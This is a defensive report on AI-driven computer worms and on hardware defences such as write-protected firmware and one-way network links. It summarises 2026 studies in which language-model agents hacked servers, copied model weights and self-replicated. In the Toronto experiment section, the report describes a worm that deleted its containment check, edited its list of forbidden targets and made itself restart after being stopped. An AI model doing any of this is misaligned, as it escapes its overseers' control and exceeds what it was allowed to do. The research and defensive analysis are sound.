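# Write-protected hardware and one-way links as defences against self-spreading AI malware

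## Worms, persistence and what hardware can make unchangeable

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Most defences against worms, such as antivirus programs, firewalls and security updates, are also software. Write-protected hardware and one-way links rely on physical construction instead. Write-protected hardware holds code or data that no software can alter, even software with full control of the machine. A one-way link is a network connection that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The device that provides it is called a data diode.

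*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) distinguishes worms from other malware by their ability to spread without the attacker having to break into each system separately. Many early worms travelled as email attachments and needed somebody to open them. Others, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, needed no action by the victim.

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of exploits, each of which is code that uses a particular flaw in a particular program. An exploit stops working once the program's maker releases a patch and owners install it. Patching a single flaw does less to stop an AI worm, which is malware that copies itself between machines and uses a language model to choose its attacks. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that composes a separate attack for each machine it meets.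 *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) adds that such a worm could look for flaws on unfamiliar systems and persist while defenders respond. This makes it appealing to use a barrier whose strength does not depend on which attack the worm picks. For example, a chip with no circuit for rewriting its contents keeps them unchanged whether the exploit is known or new.

### The four activities of a worm

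A worm enters a machine, runs there, survives a restart, and spreads. A defence that stops one of these activities may not stop the other three. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the American non-profit MITRE, lists fifteen goals that an attacker may have. Four of them match the worm's activities: initial access, execution, persistence and lateral movement.

A worm may enter through an exploit, a stolen password or a careless click. It runs when the machine's processor executes its code. The damage happens at this stage, because the payload (the part of the malware that encrypts or steals files, for example) has to run like any other program. MITRE's *Persistence* entry defines persistence broadly, as keeping access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. Here it means only surviving a restart or a reinstallation of the operating system, because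 write-protected hardware has no effect on password changes. Lateral movement is spread from one compromised machine to others on the same or a connected network. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes it as entering and controlling remote systems.

When a worm moves from machine A to machine B, the same event is lateral movement from A and initial access to B. A defender can therefore place a barrier at A, at B or on the link between them.

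A worm that never writes itself to disk can still cross a network and do its damage before anyone restarts the infected machines. Preventing persistence therefore limits how long an infection lasts on a given machine but does not prevent the infection. Malware can also persist for years on a machine that has no path to any other.

### Memory, disk and firmware

Whether malware survives a restart depends on where its code is stored. Running programs occupy working memory, which is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off. Malware that exists only in working memory can still open network connections, read any data its permissions allow and attack neighbouring machines. It disappears when the machine loses power, leaving little for an investigator to find afterwards.

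The disk, magnetic or solid-state, keeps its contents without power and holds the operating system, the applications and the user's files. Malware stored there survives a restart, but it runs again only if something starts it. Malware usually arranges this, as MITRE describes, by replacing or hijacking legitimate code or by adding itself to what the machine runs at start-up. The standard remedy is to erase the disk and reinstall the operating system from a clean copy.

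That cure does not reach firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. According to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, almost all electronic devices contain firmware, and owners may update it rarely or never. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft that NIST finalised the following year, divides a computer into software on top and a "platform" of hardware and firmware underneath. Reinstalling the operating system can leave the platform unchanged, so malware in the firmware survives. That malware can also run before the operating system and any security program the operating system would load. A successful attack on firmware may leave a machine that nobody can reprogram, or that only the original manufacturer can.

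Malware can hide in more than one component's firmware. The best-known firmware is the main processor's start-up code, traditionally called the BIOS and in newer machines UEFI. But Regenscheid counts tens or even hundreds of small processors in some systems, many with their own programmable firmware. The draft's list includes network controllers, graphics processors, disk drives, power supplies, some fans and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer in a server that administrators use to control it remotely. In many laptops, the first component on the main board to run code is a minor controller that manages the keyboard and battery. This controller keeps the main processor idle until it is ready itself. Industrial equipment is exposed too. MITRE's separate catalogue for industrial control systems lists replaced firmware as a means of persistence.

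Malware can persist on a machine only by writing to storage that keeps its contents through a restart. If all such storage were write-protected, nothing malicious could survive a restart there. But besides code, a machine has to store settings, such as the order in which it tries its start-up devices, and Regenscheid concedes that some of these are difficult to protect strongly because operating systems and drivers are designed to change them. A designer may therefore lock all the code and still have to leave some of the data that controls it writable.

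### Why a read-only setting in software fails

Operating systems have long let users mark a file as read-only and administrators attach a whole disk in read-only mode. These settings prevent accidents and restrict ordinary programs. How well they protect against a worm depends on the worm's privileges, the permissions the system grants to a program or user. Halstead and Righetti rank these from lowest to highest: a program confined to a restricted compartment, an ordinary user, an administrator, and the system itself. The exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya gave administrator privileges or higher.

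The operating system enforces a read-only setting, so anyone who controls the operating system, including an administrator, can turn the setting off. Microsoft acknowledges administrators' power in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws deserve a security update, revised in May 2026. It treats the line between an ordinary program and the kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary and commits to fixing serious breaches of it. It makes no such commitment for the line between an administrator and the main Windows kernel. Microsoft says administrators control a device's security and can disable security features or uninstall security updates.

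Software can protect some boundaries even against administrators. One Microsoft feature, for example, keeps cryptographic keys in a compartment isolated from the main kernel, so an attacker with administrator rights cannot copy them out in readable form. This works because the processor helps keep the enforcing code beyond the administrator's reach. Regenscheid applies the same principle to firmware, arguing that nothing that runs under the operating system, or as part of it, should be able to interfere with the components that protect the platform. For stored code, the most direct way to meet that requirement is to have the hardware block writes.

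### Three strengths of protection

Some storage is physically unchangeable. The factory fixes the contents of a mask ROM (read-only memory) in the layout of the chip, so no command can alter them. Write-once storage comes close. MITRE's *MID-064*, an entry in its guidance for embedded devices, describes processors that keep start-up code and keys in on-chip ROM or in security fuses, which a manufacturer can set but not reset. Recordable CDs and DVDs also qualify as hardware-enforced read-only media under the US government's control on non-modifiable programs, which CSF Tools' *SC-34* reproduces. A data diode can apply the same idea to a network by using an optical fibre from the sending side to the receiving side and none back, so software on the receiving side has no return path to switch on.

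Making code unchangeable also makes its bugs permanent. Regenscheid calls the protection of ROM strong but notes that the manufacturer cannot fix bugs in it. The protection also covers only the stored bits, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in the code every time it runs.

A weaker arrangement is a hardware lock that opens under set conditions, usually a restart or the movement of a physical switch. Solid-state drives offer several levels of protection. Debian's *libnvme(2)*, a programmer's manual for drives that follow the NVMe standard, lists three write-protected states: one that software can cancel, one that lasts until the drive loses power, and one that is permanent. The drive's own controller enforces all three by running firmware, so the protection depends on that firmware being secure.

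A lock that opens at each restart allows writing until it closes again, so its protection depends on what code runs before then. Regenscheid's rule is that the protection must either be on at all times or take effect before the machine runs any code from outside the trusted update process.

A write-protect switch allows changes only when a person operates it. Regenscheid calls this condition "unambiguous physical presence", meaning a local user whom malware cannot impersonate. A dedicated button or a jumper (a small removable connector on a circuit board) can meet this requirement, but a command typed over a remote console or a confirmation box that malware could answer cannot. Many programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run control programs for machinery, already have a key switch of this kind. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) advises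 operators to leave the key in the "Run" position except while somebody is programming the controller.

The most common arrangement allows changes at any time if they carry a valid digital signature. The manufacturer computes the signature from the update and a private key. The device stores the matching public key, uses it to check the signature, and rejects the update if the check fails. The public key and the checking code belong to the root of trust, the component that everyone assumes is correct and from which all later checks start. That assumption is a strong one because, as Regenscheid notes, a root of trust's misbehaviour cannot be detected.

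Vendors often sell signature-checked storage as immutable, but a signed update can change it. This exposes it to attacks that have no counterpart in a mask ROM. Someone who steals the private key can sign malware that the device will accept. An attacker can also install an old, properly signed version of the firmware that has a known flaw, unless the device blocks downgrades. Regenscheid's draft provides for both dangers but still prefers signed updates as the normal route, because they let the manufacturer repair firmware. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it does not suit a buyer who needs storage that software cannot change.

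A buyer cannot rely on the word "immutable" to mean that hardware blocks changes. HCD iTC's *HCD0010*, a ruling by the group that writes international security requirements for printers and copiers, dealt with a complaint that the requirements demanded an "immutable" root of trust without defining the term. The group adopted NIST's definition, under which something is immutable if it cannot be changed in the field by means the manufacturer intended, and removed the words that referred to hardware write protection. Firmware with no official update route therefore counts as immutable even if no physical barrier blocks an unofficial one, while firmware with an official route does not. Hardware-enforced immutability, as used here, means that a physical or silicon-level barrier stops even software with full privileges from changing stored code or data. Mask ROM always meets that standard, and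 a hardware lock meets it while the lock is closed.

### Operational technology and office computing

Much of the interest in these barriers comes from operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment in power stations, waterworks, factories and railways. OT needs different defences from office computing. NIST puts the working life of an office component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, and some whole systems run for more than 20, long after the vendor has stopped issuing fixes. Anti-malware software may not exist for a programmable logic controller (PLC). Owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead, both vendor and user have to test an update before it is installed, and a restart that would be a minor nuisance in an office may be unacceptable during an industrial process. Office security usually puts the confidentiality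 of data first, while OT security puts safety first, then availability and integrity, and confidentiality last.

Equipment that runs the same program for a decade, and that nobody can patch promptly, looks like a good candidate for write-protected storage. But restarting a machine to clear malware is awkward where a restart needs weeks of notice, as is flipping a switch by hand at an unstaffed site a long drive away.

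The mechanisms differ in which of the four activities they can stop. Write protection acts on what a machine stores, so any direct effect should be on persistence. A data diode acts on what passes between networks, so it can affect entry and spread. Measured boot, a start-up process that records a fingerprint of each piece of code before it runs, blocks nothing by itself and helps only if another machine acts on the record. None of the three directly stops a worm already in a machine from running in memory.

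## What AI worms have done in tests and what they need from a machine

In 2026 three research groups published experiments on whether a language model can spread from machine to machine without human help. A group led from the University of Toronto ran a complete worm on a simulated company network. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, measured how often a model could break into a server and install a working model there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried small models on cheap household devices. All three groups attacked only machines they had set up for the purpose.

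### A worm on a simulated company network

Guan and colleagues, the Toronto group, ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 virtual machines (software imitations of computers). The network included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and simulated smaller devices such as a camera, a printer and an industrial sensor. Each run began with one infected machine and no map of the network, and nobody steered the worm afterwards. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and left a running copy of itself on 20.4. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network. The paper gives this share as 73.8%, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities rather than by the 33 machines.

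The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It was slow because each target required hundreds of queries to the language model, whereas a conventional worm replays its exploit as fast as the network allows. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The most common fault was badly formed attack code, even where the worm had chosen a suitable attack. Copies on other machines made up for these failures by retrying the same targets. Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a working copy of itself 88% of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had written for it.

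Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers gave the worm access to the public advisories during the runs, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is the study's best evidence that patching quickly matters more against such a worm, because the model could use a flaw that was only weeks old without retraining.

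The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran antivirus or other defensive software, and the network was flat, meaning every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this density of weak machines artificial. Their results measure how well a model can work out an attack on a vulnerable machine, but they are poor evidence of how fast a worm would cross a network where most machines are patched and someone is watching the traffic.

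The main runs also simplified how the worm got computing power. Five of the 33 machines stood for servers with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs large language models, but the worm's reasoning came from a pool of 30 GPUs shared among the 15 runs. The researchers tested separately whether the worm could set up its own model on a GPU machine to which it already had the administrator's credentials. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. In 30 of 32 attempts on the same machines, it launched a copy that could rely on a model elsewhere.

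### Copying the model to a hacked server

Palisade's May 2026 paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, focuses on that harder step, moving a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model). In the main test, the target was a server running a web application built for the experiment, with one easily exploited flaw. The researchers gave the model the server's address and told it to break in and install a working model. They counted a success only if the new copy answered queries.

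Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. The larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 47. These counts exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which were 11 of 59 for the smaller model and 77 of 124 for the larger one.

The tests also included two closed models, whose makers keep the weights on their own servers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. A closed model has no access to its own weights, so both installed those of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores show how well a more capable model can do the work, but are not evidence that Claude or GPT could spread this way.

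The Claude models seldom had trouble breaking in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, improved mainly at transferring the weights and getting the model to run.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different flaw at each step. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This was a single successful chain, so it doesn't provide a success rate. In repeated laboratory trials with the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third produced a working copy.

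### Small models on household devices

Both of those experiments relied on server-grade GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated for Anthropic whether a worm could run without them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), an article in the magazine *Fortune*, reported that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model alone, but together the boxes ran it slowly.

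That test showed that the hardware could run a model, but it did not show that a worm could take over the hardware. To test spreading, Anthropic placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The worm had to find the other computers, copy itself to them and get a model running on each one. GLM-5.2, a comparatively large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

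No small model replicated from start to finish. Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They calculated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continued, and that small self-replicating models might follow soon after. This estimate extrapolates from a trend, and a small model that matched GLM-5.2 in a simplified test would still face the problem of getting into real devices.

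One result suggests that a worm may improve as it spreads. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm that works this way needs somewhere to store its notes.

### What a worm needs from a machine

The experiments show that an AI worm needs more from its surroundings than a conventional worm does. The heaviest requirement is computing power.

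| Model | Hardware that ran it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model of 2025, not named | One GPU with 80 GB of memory | Guan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two GPUs with 80 GB each | *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One GPU with 80 GB | *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 TV boxes with 4 GB each | Nolan |

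Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs were shipped in four years, most of them large enough to run their worm's model. But these GPUs are concentrated in particular places, and Palisade's researchers concede that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have a suitable one. A programmable logic controller or a control-room workstation would normally have no comparable GPU.

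A machine without a GPU can still carry the worm if it can reach a machine that has one. In the Toronto design, 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU, and copies of the worm on them sent prompts to a model elsewhere and acted on the replies. The worm took over one of these machines, the imitation industrial sensor, in 13 of 18 attempts. But a copy on a machine without a GPU can choose new attacks only while it has a two-way connection to a machine that runs the model.

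The weights also take up space. Those of Qwen3.5-122B came to about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 27 GB, and one with 9 billion about 9 GB. The machine has to store the weights and then hold them in working memory while the model runs. The weights also have to be sent to the machine. Sending 119 GB takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than a day at ten megabits per second, a plausible speed for a remote industrial site.

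A worm also needs a network route to its targets, and those targets must have a weakness it can exploit. The tests supplied both. Every machine in the Toronto network could reach every other, and Palisade's model was given the address of its target. Palisade's researchers think that finding GPU servers that are reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The route is the only one of a worm's needs that a network barrier can remove directly.

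It is less clear whether a worm needs persistence. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no means of surviving on a machine, and it still spread to most of the network within a week. A possible reason comes from one run that they excluded from the main results. In that run, the worm found administrators' passwords that the researchers had packaged with it by mistake, and it spread unusually fast. After 80 hours they stopped every copy they knew of but missed one, which set off a second wave of infections. As long as one running copy can reach the other machines, the worm can reinfect a machine that has lost it.

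In two runs, the worm changed operating system settings so that its copy would start again if somebody stopped it. Guan and colleagues had neither asked for this nor rewarded it, and they removed the changes when they found them. They did not test whether the copies would have survived a restart of the machine, although such settings often let a program do so. Reinstalling the operating system would have removed both changes. Guan and colleagues report no attempt by the worm to hide in firmware.

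A year earlier, persistence had looked like a weak point. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on a computer and persisting there for long periods. The five leading models they tested did many of the tasks but struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which developed the tests, argued for detecting such abilities early because harm from self-replication might be especially hard to reverse.

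RepliBench scored models on whether they could keep a deployment going, while the Toronto paper describes two occasions on which a worm tried to and gives no count of failures. Those occasions show that a worm may try to persist on its own initiative, but not that it would be good at it. A defender should probably plan for the attempt.

### Working without an operator

An attacker adapting to an unfamiliar network has usually had to stay in contact with the machines already infected, sending commands over the internet and receiving the results. Defenders can interrupt the attack by blocking that connection or seizing the server at the other end. Copies of a worm that relied on a commercial language model would similarly have to contact the provider, which could refuse or limit their requests or close the account.

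An open-weight model removes the need for either contact. Anyone with its weights and suitable hardware can run it without permission from its maker or a connection to them. The worm passes the result of each attempt to a model on the same machine, or on another infected one, and the model chooses what to try next. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at the AI companies would not halt such a worm. Once several infected machines run the model, removing any one machine would not stop the worm either.

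Malware that gets into a network cut off from the internet, on a USB stick for example, ordinarily has only the instructions it came with. An AI worm that had brought its model along and found a machine able to run it could go on devising attacks inside the network, although isolation would still make entry harder and keep the worm from spreading outwards.

The Toronto runs did not fully demonstrate this independence. Copies on newly infected machines sent their model queries back through the chain of earlier copies to the starting machine, which forwarded them to the researchers' GPU pool. The worm also installed software from a local store that imitated the internet. Palisade's chain across four countries is stronger evidence, because each machine ran its own copy of the model. Most of the successful copies in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* took their weights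 directly from the previous machine. Some downloaded them from a public website, which a worm on an isolated network could not do.

### What the sceptics say

Much of the criticism concerns how easy the targets were. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own testing software launched the worm, that the researchers told it to spread, and that they had left the target machines open, with no password. Nolan quotes him as writing that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate the claim in its headline. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another complaint, that the model controlling the worm did not run on the devices it was infecting. If so, the trials tested whether a capable model could direct replication, but not whether the devices could have sustained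 replication by themselves.

Palisade's tests drew similar objections. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, thought the test environments were weakly defended and that ordinary monitoring would have changed the outcome. Moving a model's weights is also conspicuous, because it means sending tens of gigabytes to each new victim, which few kinds of malware need to do. A machine that suddenly begins running a language model uses power and processor time that an administrator can notice. The Toronto worm produced regular traffic patterns that a monitoring system could look for, since its makers had left out any means of concealment.

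The researchers concede most of these criticisms but dispute how much they matter. Guan and colleagues say that most real attacks already exploit known flaws, unpatched systems and careless settings, which are the weaknesses they planted. That is a fair defence of the kind of weakness they chose, but not of putting one on every machine. On noise, Palisade's researchers point out that companies working with AI move large model files all the time, and that their model transferred the weights by several different methods, so a defender has no single pattern to look for. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation took ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

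Whether other traffic would hide a transfer of model weights depends on the network. In a data centre full of AI servers, another 100 GB transfer may well pass unnoticed. On the control network of a waterworks, where machines exchange small amounts of data in regular patterns, it would stand out to anyone monitoring the network. But the worm would not have to send weights to most of the machines there, because a copy that uses a model running elsewhere exchanges only text with it. The large transfer might therefore happen only once, or on the office network before the worm reached the controllers.

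Other experts, interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, worried less about an AI spreading of its own accord than about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. The distinction matters little to a defender choosing equipment, because a write-protected chip or a one-way link works the same way whoever launched the attack.

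Attackers are already using AI against the kind of organisation that might buy write-protected hardware or one-way links. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (*Newsweek*, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*). An AI-enabled campaign need not involve a worm, so the warning is better evidence that attackers are interested in these targets than that they are using self-spreading malware.

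### Hardware protections in the tests

None of the three worm experiments tested a worm against write-protected firmware, measured boot or a data diode. The Toronto targets were virtual machines, and Palisade used rented virtual machines and containers (isolated compartments that share one operating system). Anthropic's eight targets were imitation devices, and it used 15 real TV boxes only to show that a model could run on them.

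One of the weaknesses the Toronto group planted was in an imitation printer, which accepted unsafe firmware updates. Guan and colleagues report that the worm took control of the printer in 14 of 22 attempts. Accepting only properly signed updates would have closed that route. But the printer was virtual and had no physical chip where malware could survive a reinstallation, so the result shows how the worm got in but not whether it could have remained after a reinstallation.

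The group's own containment was the nearest thing to a test of protection. The worm's code included a list of addresses it was not to attack and a check that it was running inside the laboratory network. Several times, the worm edited the list or deleted the check when it got in the way. The controls in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines from outside them, held because the worm had no privileges there. The hypervisor blocked traffic out of the test network and kept the first copy's program files read-only. Guan and colleagues made it their rule that whatever enforces a limit must sit where the worm cannot reach it, even if the worm has full control of its own machine. NIST's guidance applies the same principle to firmware. The experiment supports placing protection outside the worm's reach, but it does not compare hardware with software protection, and a hypervisor is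 itself software that can have flaws.

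## Write-protected firmware

A computer's start-up firmware usually sits in a small flash chip soldered to the main board. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, and software can rewrite it. Early PCs kept this code in chips that nobody could change without removing them from the board. Flash replaced those chips during the 1990s because it cost less and let owners install corrected firmware themselves. Malware can use the same method to install its own firmware, so manufacturers have added protections around the chip. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid) lists three kinds of content on the chip that need protecting: the start-up code, the keys used to check updates, and the fixed settings.

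### Four layers around the flash chip

The flash chip has a small set of protection bits. Each combination of bits marks part of the memory as read-only, and the chip ignores commands to write there. The bits alone are weak protection, because software that can send commands to the chip can usually clear them. On many chips, the board's designer can have the bits stay locked while a write-protect pin is at a low voltage. If a screw or switch controls that voltage, malware cannot change it.

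Google's Chromebooks use the write-protect pin in a way that still lets the maker repair the firmware. In early models, a screw in the main board held the pin in its protected state, and in later ones a security chip does so. The protection covers only the first code to run and a recovery routine. The rest of the firmware stays rewritable, and the protected code checks its signature at each start.

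The second layer is in the chipset, the companion chip through which the processor reaches the flash. On Intel PCs, the chipset can block writes to chosen parts of the flash until the next restart. It can also allow writes only from system management mode, a privileged state in which the processor runs only firmware code, hidden from the operating system. The firmware has to set these locks every time the machine starts. If the manufacturer's code fails to set one, a program with administrator rights may be able to write to the flash.

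Signed updates are the authorised way to change write-protected firmware. Regenscheid requires both the manufacturer's signature and permission from the owner or an administrator acting for the owner. A worm with a stolen administrator password may be able to grant that permission, but it cannot sign its own firmware without the manufacturer's private key.

Some servers add a separate chip between the flash memory and the processor. It holds the processor idle at power-on while it checks the firmware, restores a clean copy if the check fails, and can block unwanted writes afterwards.

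| Protection | Who can lift it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Protection bits alone | Software that can send commands to the flash chip | At any time |
| Protection bits with the write-protect pin | A person who can reach the screw or switch | Whenever that person changes it |
| Chipset locks | The start-up firmware, or code in system management mode | Before the locks close at each start, or later where the lock leaves that mode able to write |
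| Signed updates | The holder of the manufacturer's private key, with the owner's permission | During an update |
| Separate checking chip | The holder of the key for that chip's own firmware | During an update of the chip |

Only the write-protect pin with a physical control blocks firmware writes from all software at all times. The other layers depend on code being correct or on a key staying secret.

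### One corrupted image, from update to repair

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) group these mechanisms into protection, detection and recovery. To see how these three functions work together, suppose that malware with administrator rights on a server has added its own code to a copy of the start-up firmware.

Protection comes first. When the malware submits the altered image as an update, the signature check fails and the server discards the image. The locks are meant to stop the malware from bypassing this check by writing directly to the flash chip. If they work, the altered image never reaches the chip.

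If one lock was open, however, and the image is now in the flash, code in the root of trust checks the stored firmware at the next start, before the processor runs it, and finds that it no longer matches what the manufacturer signed. A machine that Regenscheid would classify only as "Protected" may be unable to repair itself. It may raise an alarm or refuse to start, leaving the repair to an administrator.

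In the third function, recovery, the machine replaces the corrupted image with a clean one. The copy may come from a second flash chip, the network or a hidden part of the disk. *Signed Recovery*, a chapter in a guide to the firmware trust chain, attributes protection on Intel machines to signed updates and a feature called BIOS Guard. Boot Guard provides part of the detection by checking the first block of firmware before the processor runs it.

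The owner has to choose which firmware version the machine restores. If the machine restores the version that the malware broke into, the malware can break in again, and Regenscheid warns of a cycle of attack and recovery. Automatic recovery is useful when an attack hits many machines at once, because nobody has to visit each one. But it may overwrite evidence investigators would need, so some owners prefer the machine to stop and wait for a person.

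NIST calls a platform "Resilient" only if every device it needs to start and run meets the guidelines for all three functions. If a simple component can't check or repair itself, a more capable one can do so for it. A hard drive's controller may need its own root of trust, separate from the main board's.

### From CIH to LoJax

The CIH virus, the first malware to attack start-up firmware on a large scale, faced almost none of these protections. Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taiwan, wrote it in 1998. It spread through infected programs on Windows 95 and 98, and on 26 April its most widespread version tried to overwrite the firmware with garbage so that the computer could not start. Ducklin (2018) explains in *20 years ago today! What we can learn from the CIH virus* that computers did not check signatures on firmware updates at the time. Many flash chips also accepted writes from any program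 that used an access pattern described in the chip maker's documentation.

Many boards had a jumper that could block writing, but manufacturers often shipped them with the protection off to make updates easier. Some jumpers also protected only a small part of the chip. According to *firmware upgrades*, a mailing-list post (Kankovsky, 1999), a board maker told customers that the jumper mattered only when they rewrote the boot block, the first code to run, on Intel flash chips. After analysing the CIH virus, the security company Sophos rewired the vulnerable computers in its laboratory. Ducklin describes a front-panel switch that physically disconnected the signal allowing writes, so that researchers could run malware without risk to the firmware.

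CIH had little immediate influence on other malware writers. In April 2011 NIST still called it the only publicly known malware to have attacked start-up firmware on a significant number of computers, according to Route Fifty's *Your PC's trusty BIOS could make an attractive cyber target* (2011). NIST expected more such malware because UEFI gave different manufacturers' firmware a common structure, although most attacks would still need tailoring to a particular model. That month Cooper, Polk and colleagues (2011), in *BIOS Protection Guidelines*, asked manufacturers to authenticate updates and prevent any other way of modifying the flash. By December a NIST announcement, *Protecting computers at start-up* (2011), was citing a new example, Mebromi, which infected BIOS firmware on some PCs.

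A UEFI implant followed in 2015. Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance software, used it to keep its spying tool on targets' computers, according to Trend Micro's *LoJax UEFI Rootkit Used in Cyberespionage*. WeLiveSecurity (2018), the news site of the security company ESET, later reported LoJax, which it called the first UEFI rootkit found in actual use. A rootkit is malware built to stay hidden with high privileges. Sednit, a group also known as Fancy Bear, used LoJax against government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and wrote it to a victim's flash chip at least once. The US Department of Justice has linked the group to the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee.

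LoJax could install itself only if the flash protection had a weakness. Its installer wrote to the chip if the machine allowed it and otherwise tried a known flaw in older chipsets. WeLiveSecurity advised owners to install current firmware and to use chipsets from Intel's 2008 generation or later. The implanted code's only task was to put ordinary Windows malware back on the disk at each start, so the infection could survive both a new operating system and a new disk. To remove it, an owner had to rewrite the flash chip by hand or replace the main board.

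ESET's first advice on LoJax also wrongly said that Secure Boot, a start-up process that blocks code without an accepted signature, would have stopped the implant. ESET corrected this twelve days later. Secure Boot checks code that comes from outside the flash chip, but LoJax was already inside it. A correctly configured Boot Guard would have detected the change and stopped the machine from starting. The malware would not have run, but the owner would have been left with a computer that did not work.

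### Firmware implants since LoJax

Three later cases, all described by the Russian security company Kaspersky, are harder to learn from because it remains uncertain how the malware reached the chip. *SoK* (2023), a survey of UEFI security, cites reports on two of them, MosaicRegressor and CosmicStrand. Kaspersky found MosaicRegressor in 2020 on computers belonging to diplomats and staff of aid organisations, and reported CosmicStrand in 2022 in firmware for older Asus and Gigabyte boards. The third, MoonBounce, was also described in 2022. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) explains that it was stored in the flash chip and diverted the start-up process from there. In all three cases the machines ran the altered firmware, so any check at start-up was absent, switched off or too narrow to catch the change.

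*UEFI Memory Forensics* also cites ShadowHammer, a 2018 attack on Asus's update system, as evidence that attackers can abuse signed updates. The attackers tampered with the program that delivers Asus's updates, including firmware updates, but they are only known to have delivered a Windows backdoor, so the attack is a weaker example of a firmware implant than it may appear. It does show that a valid signature is little help if an attacker can get malicious code signed or distributed through the manufacturer.

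In 2020 the security companies Eclypsium and Advanced Intelligence found that TrickBot, criminal malware that had infected very large numbers of PCs, had gained a component that checked whether the firmware flash was writable. They did not report an implant. A criminal group with access to that many computers does not need to defeat well-configured write protection, because it can look for machines where the flash is writable.

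The best recent evidence that the protections help comes from network equipment. In September 2025 Cisco reported that attackers had altered the start-up firmware of some of its ASA 5500-X firewalls so that their malware survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco had seen this only on older models without its Secure Boot and its Trust Anchor, a hardware check on start-up code. The pattern is consistent with the protections working as designed, but it does not prove that newer models would have resisted, because attackers may have preferred the older ones.

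Write-protecting the firmware does not protect the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Malware can therefore run before the operating system without hiding in the flash chip. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (October 2026) describes one example, BlackX, which attacks the boot loader.

### How often machines leave the locks open

Few figures exist for how many shipped machines have open firmware locks, and the available ones are indirect. Sophos estimated at the time of CIH that about 75% of computers in the UK were immune to the virus's attack on firmware. That estimate depends on how many machines had hardware vulnerable to CIH's particular method, and another program might have succeeded on a different share.

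In 2017 the security company Duo examined about 73,000 Macs in use and found that 4.2% ran a different firmware version from the one expected for their model and operating system. Owners who had installed every update could therefore still have old firmware without knowing it. The sample was large but covered only one manufacturer, and Duo checked firmware versions, not write protection.

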